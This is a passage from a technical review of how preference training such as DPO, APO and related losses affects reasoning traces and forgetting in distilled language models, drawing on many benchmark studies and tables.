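The APO loss therefore depends on whether the chosen response has become more likely than it was under the reference, as well as on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the chosen answer had lost probability in model A and gained it in model B, but the DPO loss was the same for both. With β = 1, that loss is 0.095, while the APO loss is lower for model B (−0.506) than for model A (−0.338). With β = 0.1, the APO losses are almost equal at about −0.057, because σ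 is nearly a straight line for small rewards. The anchor therefore has little effect until the response probabilities have moved some way from the reference.

APO also weights the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses separately, whereas DPO always gives them the same weight. In APO, the push on each response is proportional to σ(r) · (1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 when r is zero and shrinks as the response's probability moves away from its value under the reference model. Once a rejected response has become very unlikely, training mostly stops pushing it down, even if the chosen response has barely changed.

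Hugging Face reports that APO worked better than DPO in its internal tests. After the preference stage, SmolLM3 improved in mathematics, science, programming, instruction following, chat and multilingual tasks. But it did worse on RULER, a test of how well a model uses information in long texts.

Hugging Face traced this decline to the earlier reasoning stage rather than the preference stage. The focus on reasoning had weakened the model's handling of long texts. The preference data could not have helped much, because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. Most of the reasoning data was shorter than that anyway.

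Hugging Face recovered the loss by merging models. It averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long texts:

final weights = 0.9 × APO average + 0.1 × earlier checkpoint.

The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and kept its performance on other tasks. A 10% share of the old weights seems too small to restore an erased skill, so much of the ability to use long texts had probably survived. But a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and merging did reverse some of the changes made by training.

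### Traces and answers

SmolLM3 also shows how much a score can depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning, which users can turn on or off with a flag in the prompt. On AIME 2025, the finished model scored 36.7% with reasoning traces and 9.3% without them, using the same weights. A later training stage that made the model skip its traces could therefore cause a similar drop.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied this problem in SFT. They trained four open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning traces. At regular intervals, they measured three things:

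- accuracy over all answers
- the share of answers with a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer
- accuracy among the answers with a valid trace

Qwen3-8B stopped producing valid traces for chemistry questions altogether, but its accuracy on them rose during training, so the training would have looked successful from accuracy alone.

On GSM8K, the same model ended with valid traces in 60% of its answers and an overall accuracy of 80%. Answers with a valid trace were 98% accurate and account for about 59 of the 80 points (60% × 98%). The remaining 21 points come from the 40% of answers without a valid trace, so about 53% of those were correct. The model may have skipped its trace more often on certain kinds of question, which would affect this comparison. Even so, the figures suggest that it could still solve arithmetic problems well when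 it reasoned explicitly, but that it reasoned explicitly less often.

The format of the training data had a large effect on whether models kept their reasoning traces. Developers can represent a missing trace with an empty reasoning block or leave the block out. On chemistry questions, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept valid traces in 71% of answers when the data included empty blocks and in none when it left them out. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, leaving the block out worked better. Twist and colleagues also tried keeping the empty block but excluding it from the loss, so that the model wasn't trained to leave it empty. This preserved most of Qwen3-8B's traces on arithmetic and programming problems, with little change in accuracy.

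Olmo 3 7B was harder to protect. Most of its failed traces were cut off early, and SFT on new traces from GPT-5-mini made this worse, leaving valid traces in only 22% of its GSM8K answers. Twist and colleagues tested each model on just 256 questions per benchmark and did not study preference optimisation. But preference pairs in which the chosen responses lack traces could plausibly train a model to omit them too.

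A model can stop writing reasoning traces and still keep some of what distillation taught it. To build Olmo 3 Instruct, a second set of models that answer directly, Ettinger and colleagues took the SFT version of the Think model and ran more SFT on answers without traces. For the 7B model, this cut the AIME 2024 score from 69.6 to 6.7. They also trained an intermediate version on the same direct answers but without the earlier reasoning stage. Across ten benchmarks, the version that had first learned to reason averaged 47.8, compared with 44.5 for the one that had not.

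### Using DPO to restore traces

In *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), SFT accidentally removed many reasoning traces and DPO brought them back. The team adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion weights, to Cantonese. They trained the base models on text about Hong Kong, then added the difference in weights between Qwen's reasoning models and its base models. This transferred Qwen's reasoning ability without further training, but the models tended to reason in standard written Chinese.

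The SFT stage was meant to teach translation and reasoning in Cantonese. Long reasoning traces in Cantonese did not exist, so most of the Cantonese traces were short or translated. For the 8B model, Cheng and colleagues also removed the trace from a quarter of the examples so that the model could still answer directly when asked. The model learned to answer directly too often. When they sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the answers contained no reasoning.

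Cheng and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, grade these same answers for relevance, completeness and natural Cantonese, and built preference pairs by matching high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. In 88% of the 8B model's pairs, only one response had a reasoning trace. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1, a frozen reference model and no retention term.

The table shows average scores on a benchmark of Cantonese and general knowledge. Trace lengths are in tokens, averaged over eight test prompts.

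| Stage | 8B score | 8B trace length | 30B score | 30B trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 468 | 74.4 | 1,442 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 26 | 61.9 | 158 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 332 | 64.2 | 322 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 232 | 73.2 | 155 |

DPO restored traces for all eight prompts in the 8B model and recovered about half of the 20.5 points the model had lost. The chosen responses all came from the SFT model, and the grader had no answer key, so the preference pairs could teach the model few new facts. Much of the ability must therefore have survived SFT. This supports the view that a skill that seems lost may have been redirected rather than erased, although here SFT redirected it and DPO reversed the change.

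The 30B model, by contrast, usually wrote a trace after SFT, but it often got stuck in a loop of doubting its own answer, and 24.9% of its benchmark responses hit the length limit. DPO cut that share to 12.5%. As a result, the model's MMLU score rose by 15.9 points, while its scores on the other four parts of the benchmark changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. Reinforcement learning later raised the average score by nine points while halving the length of the traces, so a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

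DPO also made the models worse at following the benchmark's answer format, which was a single letter. The share of answers in that format fell from 99% to 70% during SFT, then to 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues had required the final answer in each chosen response to be longer than the one in the rejected response, so the training rewarded extra text. The grading program then marked some correct answers wrong, so the scores after DPO understate what the models knew. With only one run per model, it is hard to say how much the results depended on the particular settings.

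Ring-Lite-Distill, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Ant Group, had a milder problem with its traces. In *Holistic Capability Preservation*, Tang, Fu and colleagues (2025) distilled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 using 2.59 million examples, then ran a second round of SFT to restore general skills such as instruction following. The average reasoning score barely changed, from 66.0 after the first round to 66.2 after the second, while the average for general skills rose from 42.9 to 70.5.

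The model still sometimes left out the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer. Tang and colleagues ran DPO on 23,000 pairs, including 3,000 that people had selected to correct these errors. The errors fell from 94 to 49 on a set of test questions. But the results table has no reasoning scores for the DPO model, and fewer format errors don't show that it still solved as many problems. Many of the other pairs used long responses as the rejected ones to discourage repetition, which could also have discouraged useful reasoning.

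### Preference data built to help reasoning

All four pipelines used the preference stage to improve reasoning, the format of traces, or both. When the preference pairs contain reasoning, DPO continues to train that skill. High scores after these stages therefore don't show that reasoning would survive preference training on something else, such as the tone of emails.

The developers also chose settings that favoured retention. Cheng and colleagues set the peak learning rate for DPO at one-tenth of the rate for SFT and trained for a single pass. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a small Microsoft model trained with the same order of stages, where the DPO rate was one-twentieth of the distillation rate, again for a single pass. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and used benchmark scores to pick the best candidates. That is sensible when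 building a model, but it means the published scores come from runs that went well.

In some experiments on Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and further training did not help or made them worse. AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point. The same preference stage can therefore improve one kind of reasoning after it has begun to damage another.

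Preference data often favours long responses, so Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the model's answers shorter and easier to read, but lowered its AIME and MATH scores compared with DPO on unfiltered pairs. After reinforcement learning, the version with shorter answers performed better overall, so the lower mathematics scores had not meant a lasting loss of ability.

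## Controlled tests on models with distilled reasoning

The developers of Olmo 3 and similar models changed many things at once, but smaller experiments started from one model and varied the preference pairs or the loss. DPO usually improved distilled reasoning by a few points, though a few runs failed badly. In the best-documented failure, the model kept reasoning and never gave an answer.

### Preferring long traces to short solutions

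Distillation teaches a model to write long reasoning traces, and one way to reinforce this is to train the model to prefer long traces to short solutions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this method ThinkPO in *Thinking Preference Optimization*. They first distilled reasoning into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then paired some of those traces, as the chosen responses, with short solutions from an ordinary mathematics model. Both responses reached the same answer in about four-fifths of the roughly 10,000 pairs, so the pairs mostly taught the model to prefer long reasoning, whether or not it led to a better answer.

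They also tried ThinkPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1. The table shows accuracy in per cent. OlympiadBench contains competition problems.

| | Their distilled model, before | After ThinkPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After ThinkPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.8 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| GPQA | 35.4 | 36.9 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
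| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Average | 55.3 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 66.0 |

The headline result, an 8.6% gain in accuracy for the first model, is an average of relative gains. The model's average accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the relative gain comes from AIME, where the model solved eight of the 30 problems, up from six. DeepSeek's model solved 19 more of the 500 MATH problems but four fewer on AIME, which pulled its average down. That drop on AIME may be due to chance, since AIME scores rose in four of the study's six distilled models and fell in two.

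ThinkPO was not a substitute for distillation. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with ordinary SFT on short solutions, the model's MATH score rose only from 57.8 to 59.0. Every distilled 7B model in the study scored at least 73 before ThinkPO.

To see whether the length gap mattered, they trained another distilled model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, on three sets of 1,000 pairs. The average gap in the widest set was more than seven times that in the narrowest. The narrowest set gave the best average score, 58.2, against 55.2 for the middle set and 55.7 for the widest. But nearly all of this difference came from AIME. On the other four tests, the averages were 66.0, 65.6 and 65.5 respectively, all slightly above the model's starting average of 64.7.

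### Better and worse traces from the same teacher

In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs of DeepSeek-R1 responses to mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and general questions. The chosen response was DeepSeek-R1's best attempt at a problem, and the rejected one had failed a check. Offline reinforcement learning here means training on stored responses, as DPO does. The starting model, DeepDistill-32B, had also learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

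The chosen responses were about 11% longer on average. A long response can gain or lose more log-probability than a short one, because it has more tokens. Tian and colleagues therefore compared plain DPO with length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO), which gives less weight to the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one:

log-probability used = log p(tokens up to the shorter length) + α · log p(remaining tokens).

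They set α to 0.3. If one response has 5,000 tokens and the other has 4,000, each of the last 1,000 tokens in the longer one has 30% of its usual weight.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Average | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.8 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 71.6 | 6,273 |
| After DPO | 78.5 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 7,839 |
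| After LD-DPO | 77.5 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 89.0 | 74.9 | 7,445 |

Plain DPO preserved the distilled skills in mathematics, science and programming. The model's average score fell only because it became 13 points worse at following precise instructions, even though about 4,000 of the training prompts tested this skill. LD-DPO avoided this loss.

Tian and colleagues blame DPO's bias towards long, repetitive answers. But on IFEval, the DPO model's answers averaged 1,363 tokens and the LD-DPO model's averaged 1,307. A 4% difference seems too small to explain a 15-point gap, so the two losses probably changed the content of the answers as well as their length.

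### Penalising correct steps

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drop in any mathematics score in these studies, among its baselines. Its four starting models had gone through ordinary SFT on synthetic mathematics problems with worked solutions, not on the long traces of a reasoning model, so the results are only indirect evidence about distilled reasoning.

The study compared three ways of using preferences. Plain DPO compares a whole correct solution with a whole incorrect one. Step-DPO puts the correct early steps into the prompt and compares only a correct next step with an incorrect one. Full-Step-DPO uses whole solutions but weights each step by a score from a separate model that estimates whether the step is sound. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

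| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

Plain DPO lowered the Qwen2 model's score by 61 points on GSM8K and by 33.9 points on MATH, from 53.9 to 20.0. Neither step-wise method lowered any GSM8K score, and the largest drop either caused on MATH was 0.8 points, for Step-DPO on Llama.

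Xu, Mao and colleagues favour the explanation that an incorrect solution often begins with correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of those steps along with that of the mistake. This depends on whether the correct and incorrect solutions open with the same words. If both start with "100 ÷ 12 is about 8.3", the model predicts that opening from the same prompt, so its probability cancels out of the loss. But if the incorrect solution starts with "Dividing 100 by 12 gives 8.3", the openings don't cancel, and DPO penalises a correct step. Step-DPO avoids this by putting the correct steps in the prompt, where the loss doesn't apply.

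The success of Full-Step-DPO is weaker evidence for this explanation. In a rejected solution, it gives step i a weight of

exp(−γ · rᵢ) / Σ exp(−γ · rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the step's score, between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.5. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their weights are 28%, 30% and 42%. More than half of the downward push still falls on the two good steps. No step can ever get more than about 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution, yet this method scored 62 points higher than plain DPO on Qwen2.

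The weights also add up to 1 for each solution, so a long rejected solution no longer has more total weight than a short chosen one, which could account for some of the improvement. The penalty on correct steps doesn't explain why the Qwen2 model collapsed while DeepSeekMath improved slightly. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the Qwen2 model had lost the ability to do arithmetic or had started producing unusable text.

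### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, documented what a failing model wrote. They distilled reasoning into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from two larger ordinary models rather than a dedicated reasoning model. A search program prompted these teachers to split up a problem, propose steps, check them and go back after a mistake. SFT on the successful paths improved all the measured scores.

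Yin and colleagues then ran DPO with correct paths as the chosen responses and incorrect paths as the rejected ones. The model began to repeat itself and question its work without finishing. They call this "formalistic long-time thinking", meaning that the model imitates the form of long reasoning without its logic.

They added repairs one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The table shows the score on each test and, in brackets, the share of responses with no answer in the required format. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange stacked blocks. The last column shows results for a test of following instructions over several turns in English.

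| | MATH | Blocksworld | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51.4 (5.4%) | 12.4 (1.8%) | 76.6 (1.7%) |
| After DPO | 41.8 (31.8%) | 2.0 (93.6%) | 6.3 (90.9%) |
| + shorter chosen traces | 28.0 (46.4%) | 6.8 (44.6%) | 44.7 (44.7%) |
| + conservative DPO | 48.6 (15.0%) | 4.4 (47.4%) | 66.4 (15.6%) |
| + retention term | 48.6 (8.6%) | 8.6 (9.0%) | 78.9 (1.9%) |
| + masked shared openings | 51.0 (5.8%) | 12.6 (10.2%) | 77.2 (1.9%) |

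Most of the damage from DPO came from missing answers. After SFT, the model answered 94.6% of the MATH problems, and 54% of those answers were correct. After DPO, it answered only 68.2%, but 61% of those answers were correct. It may have finished the easier problems more often, which would inflate the 61% figure. Even so, DPO evidently did not erase the distilled skill, although the model often failed to finish its reasoning.

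The evidence on trace length is mixed. In a separate comparison, choosing shorter correct traces for the preference data cut the share of unproductive responses on MATH from 28.4% to 16.2%. But when Yin and colleagues used shorter correct traces with plain DPO, the model improved on Blocksworld and instruction following but did much worse on MATH.

Conservative DPO helped more consistently. It assumes that each preference label is wrong with a small probability ε and uses the loss

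−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m),

where m is the reward margin. This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is about 2.2, and the gradient reverses if training goes further. Like IPO, conservative DPO therefore stops the margin from growing indefinitely.

The retention term mainly helped the model reach an answer. At half strength, it cut missing answers on Blocksworld from 47.4% to 12.8%, and at full strength to 9.0%. MATH accuracy stayed between 48.0 and 50.0 at every strength tested, including zero.

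The last repair, masking, sets the log-probabilities of a pair's shared opening to zero, but these already cancel in the DPO loss, so it is unclear why masking would help. They also cancel in conservative DPO, whose loss depends only on the margin. If masking did help, it must have worked through another part of training, for example by removing the shared opening from the retention term. The two runs may also have differed by chance.

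Together, the repairs brought the model's MATH score back to 51.0, close to the 51.4 it had after SFT and before DPO. They show how to avoid the damage, but with no gain over SFT on MATH, there is little reason to run this preference stage.

### Preferring shorter traces

Developers often want shorter reasoning traces, the opposite of what ThinkPO produces, because long traces are slow and expensive. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how to shorten the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 1.5B counterpart, both of which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of almost 10,000 problems in the MATH training data.

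One comparison used a pairing rule from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model. The chosen response is the shortest correct solution. The rejected response is either an incorrect solution longer than the chosen one or a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long. The comparison covered three ways of training the 7B model on this data. The last column gives the average length of the correct MATH solutions.

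| | AIME 2024 | MATH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.8 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 54.4 | 90.8 | 1,891 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| DPO with retention term | 55.8 | 92.8 | 2,373 |

DPO shortened the solutions but lowered accuracy on both tests. Adding the retention term shortened them further and raised accuracy slightly above its level before training. SFT alone on the same solutions also lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from combining the two losses.

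Plain DPO did much more damage outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model's score fell from 31.3 to 17.0, although the preference data contained no programming problems. The traces for its correct programs were also about half as long as before, so the model had evidently shortened its reasoning in programming too, where it still needed length. The 1.5B model's programming score did not change. Pan and colleagues tested the retention term on these same pairs only in mathematics. Their full method, which uses the term with better-constructed pairs, raised the 7B model's programming score to 35.0.

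To find out why plain DPO failed, they tracked the probabilities of both responses in 1,000 pairs during training. Both probabilities fell in 75.4% of pairs and rose in 21.2%. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, the intended effect of DPO, in only 3.4%. They attribute the fall in both probabilities, known as likelihood displacement, to pairs whose responses are nearly identical, because an update that makes one response less likely then does the same to the other.

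Let c and r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After a small DPO step, those log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: c · c − c · r
rejected: c · r − r · r.

Suppose c · c = 1, r · r = 4 and c · r = 1.5. The chosen response then changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, so the gap widens by 2 even though both become less likely. If a retention term doubles the upward push on the chosen response, the changes become +0.5 and −1. The gap then widens by only 1.5, but the chosen response becomes more likely.

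Similarity makes c · r large, but the probability of the chosen response falls only if the rejected response also has the larger gradient. This is more likely when the rejected response is longer, because more tokens contribute to its gradient. Pairs built to favour brevity may therefore have both a large c · r and a larger gradient for the rejected response. Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether c · r is large, since Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement.

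ChainPrune builds its chosen traces by merging equivalent steps from several solutions and looking for a path with few steps and tokens. After training on these pairs with the retention term, the 7B model scored 58.3 on AIME and 93.0 on MATH, and its correct MATH solutions were 41% shorter than before training.

### Stability and peak accuracy

A retention term or a larger β can stabilise training. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a larger β reduces accuracy. They distilled reasoning into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three passes over 78,000 correct traces, then ran one pass of preference training on 53,000 pairs of correct traces and incorrect ones, which developers usually discard when distilling reasoning.

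In the first comparison, the run with β = 0.001 reached 80.9% on MATH before accuracy and the probabilities of both responses collapsed. Runs with β = 0.01 and 0.1 stayed stable but peaked at 80.3% and 78.3%. However, the learning rate was ten times lower for β = 0.01 and a hundred times lower for β = 0.1. These rates were meant to make the initial steps equal, but the optimiser was a version of Adam, which largely cancels out differences in gradient size, so the runs with a larger β probably took much smaller steps.

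A fairer comparison used four learning rates for each of the two smaller β values. The best run peaked at 82.3% with β = 0.001 and at 81.2% with β = 0.01. This is modest evidence that a larger β limits peak accuracy, since the gap is only about one point and is between the best checkpoints of two sets of runs.

As β shrinks, DPO approaches the same simple loss as when the reference always equals the current model: a difference between log-probabilities. Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), the method that Xu, Peng and colleagues propose, starts from a length-adjusted version of this difference and weakens the push on incorrect traces:

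loss = −log p(chosen) / length(chosen) + α · log p(rejected) / length(rejected).

In REDI's loss, α sets the strength of the push away from incorrect traces relative to the push toward correct ones. With α = 0, the method is SFT on the correct traces. With α = 1, the two pushes are equally strong, and training collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With α = 0.8, training stayed stable at the same rate. The loss at this setting equals 0.8 times the equal-strength loss plus 0.2 times an SFT loss on the correct trace, so REDI already contains a retention term.

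Training is stable in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. Xu, Peng and colleagues offer a proof that training converges, but it assumes the loss has a finite minimum. There is no such minimum when α is above zero, because the model can always lower the loss by making rejected traces less likely.

The table shows the best checkpoint for each method. The average covers five benchmarks, and the last column is the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

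| | Average | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three passes of SFT | 41.9 | 76.7 | 18.1 | 53.3 |
| DPO, β = 0.001 | 47.2 | 81.3 | 24.6 | 63.3 |
| SimPO | 47.2 | 81.1 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| REDI, α = 1 | 47.7 | 81.7 | 25.8 | 63.3 |
| REDI, α = 0.8 | 48.3 | 81.7 | 27.3 | 66.7 |

All four methods improved on the distilled model. DPO also matched or raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts on each of the five benchmarks, so it did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve. REDI lowered this share on one benchmark, from 86.7% to 81.9%.

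More distillation could have produced part of the gain. Two further passes of SFT raised the average from 41.9 to 45.8, so DPO's advantage over continued SFT was 1.4 points. Running REDI after all five passes gave 49.5, slightly more than the 48.6 of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on about six times as many examples.

In the best REDI run, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect traces fell steadily while accuracy rose. In ChainPrune, the same kind of fall accompanied lower accuracy, so a decline in the chosen response's probability isn't by itself evidence that reasoning is getting worse. Xu, Peng and colleagues distinguish the harmless slow decline from a collapse, in which both probabilities drop sharply along with accuracy.

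### Correct answers and coherent steps

Many of these experiments use the final answer to decide which trace is better. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the final answer is what the model learns from. They started with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, as its developers had released it, so the results don't separate the effect of distillation from that of the rest of its earlier training.

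They first confirmed that a finding by Olmo 3's developers, made with preference pairs from two Qwen models, also holds for reasoning. SFT on traces from a weak 7B model lowered Nemotron's mathematics scores, but DPO with those traces as the preferred responses and a 3B model's traces as the rejected ones raised the scores. DPO on pairs of verified correct and incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced a similar gain.

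The next test used 3,500 problems, with all responses written by Nemotron-4B, and varied only whether the chosen and rejected answers were correct. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. All four combinations improved on this, even choosing incorrect answers over correct ones. Choosing correct answers over incorrect ones did best, at 73.0%, and pairs with two incorrect answers did worst, at 71.9%.

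On science and other technical questions, the results depended more on the rejected response:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

These differences are tiny, but they fit the idea that the model benefits more from moving away from flawed reasoning than from imitating a correct solution.

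If correctness matters so little, the signal may lie in the quality of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether it used the facts in the problem properly
- whether its overall plan made sense
- whether each step followed from the one before
- whether its calculations were accurate
- how much of it was relevant

The full set had 16,500 preference pairs, each with a chosen trace from a 32B model and a rejected one from a 3B model. Each smaller set contained the pairs with the largest difference in one quality of the traces. Training on 1,000 pairs selected this way raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, every selection came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy that the full set gave on those problems. Selecting by whether the steps followed from one another gave the most consistent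 results.

A wider capability gap between the models that wrote the responses also helped, but mainly outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues kept the 3B model for the rejected traces and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones, scores in science and programming rose steadily, while mathematics scores hardly changed. They suggest that Nemotron was already too good at mathematics to gain much. The difference in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on the judge's scale, but the other four differences grew too, so it is hard to say which of the five qualities the model was learning from.

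The experiment with reversed answers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the training signal comes from the quality of the traces. Traces that reach a correct answer are probably better reasoned on average, so choosing the incorrect ones should usually reward worse reasoning, but the model still improved. Some of the gain may come from further training on mathematical traces, whichever one the label favours. Assigning the labels at random would show how much.

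## Whether forgetting depends on who wrote the training answers

The experiments so far differ in their losses and in whether the model trained on its own answers or another model's. Several researchers argue that the source of the answers matters more than the loss, because a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. The evidence mostly supports them for SFT, provided that the model keeps writing new answers as it trains. For DPO, the most direct comparison suggests that who wrote the answers makes much less difference.

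### Learning a new task without losing old ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained the model separately on three tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. Both methods used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward for correct ones, with no KL penalty.

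Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, academic knowledge, instruction following and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that reinforcement learning and SFT each achieved. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much more. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on the benchmarks.

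### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(q ‖ p), the divergence of the trained model p from the original model q, measured on prompts from the new task. Developers could therefore estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks.

The most thorough test of this used a small image network. The network had learned to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Across hundreds of runs, a curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34%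 to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

In the image network, forgetting also depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions, then ran SFT on those labels. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

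Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with algebra 30% of the time, correctly by listing cases 10% of the time, and incorrectly 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% algebra and 25% listing. The divergence of this mixture from the original model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, and no other mixture of correct answers is closer. If every SFT answer lists cases, a model that matches the SFT data is also always correct, but it never uses algebra and its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

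This argument uses KL(p ‖ q), the opposite direction from the best predictor of forgetting. In the image network, KL(p ‖ q) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why a large shift on the new task should damage old skills.

### Four ways to train on the same questions

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT mainly in that the model learns from its own answers and becomes less likely to repeat incorrect ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which of these two differences matters.

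| | Stored answers from other models | Answers the model writes during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises correct answers only** | SFT | Reinforcement learning on correct answers |
| **Also lowers incorrect answers** | SimPO | Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) |

The two reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, and SimPO's results resembled SFT's. SFT and SimPO moved the model further from its starting point than the reinforcement learning methods did to reach the same chemistry score, and they caused more forgetting. Training on the model's own answers therefore seemed to protect earlier skills, while making incorrect answers less likely did not.

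The study did not test DPO, and the closest method it tested is SimPO. The comparison also covers only one task, and the answers in its two columns differ in when they were written as well as who wrote them. Separating the effects of timing and authorship requires training a model on its own stored answers.

### Old and new answers from the same model

Chen, Razin and colleagues ran that test for SFT in *Retaining by Doing* (2026). They used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights and taught each one to follow precise instructions, answer MMLU questions or play Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the tasks each model had not been trained on, as well as on MATH and two safety tests.

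One version of SFT used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The other used correct answers that the model itself had written before training. The table shows the average number of points the two smallest models lost on other tasks. A negative number is a gain.

| Model and new task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | SFT on its own initial answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
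| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training a model on its own initial answers did not reliably reduce forgetting. It caused less forgetting than training on the 70B model's answers in three cases and more in the other three. But when the model wrote new answers before each pass over the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and still matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. A model's own answers therefore reliably limit forgetting only if they are updated as the model changes.

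Chen and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they taught Llama models to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's method of comparing answers learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* likewise attributes the transfer of skills between domains to training on the model's own answers, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

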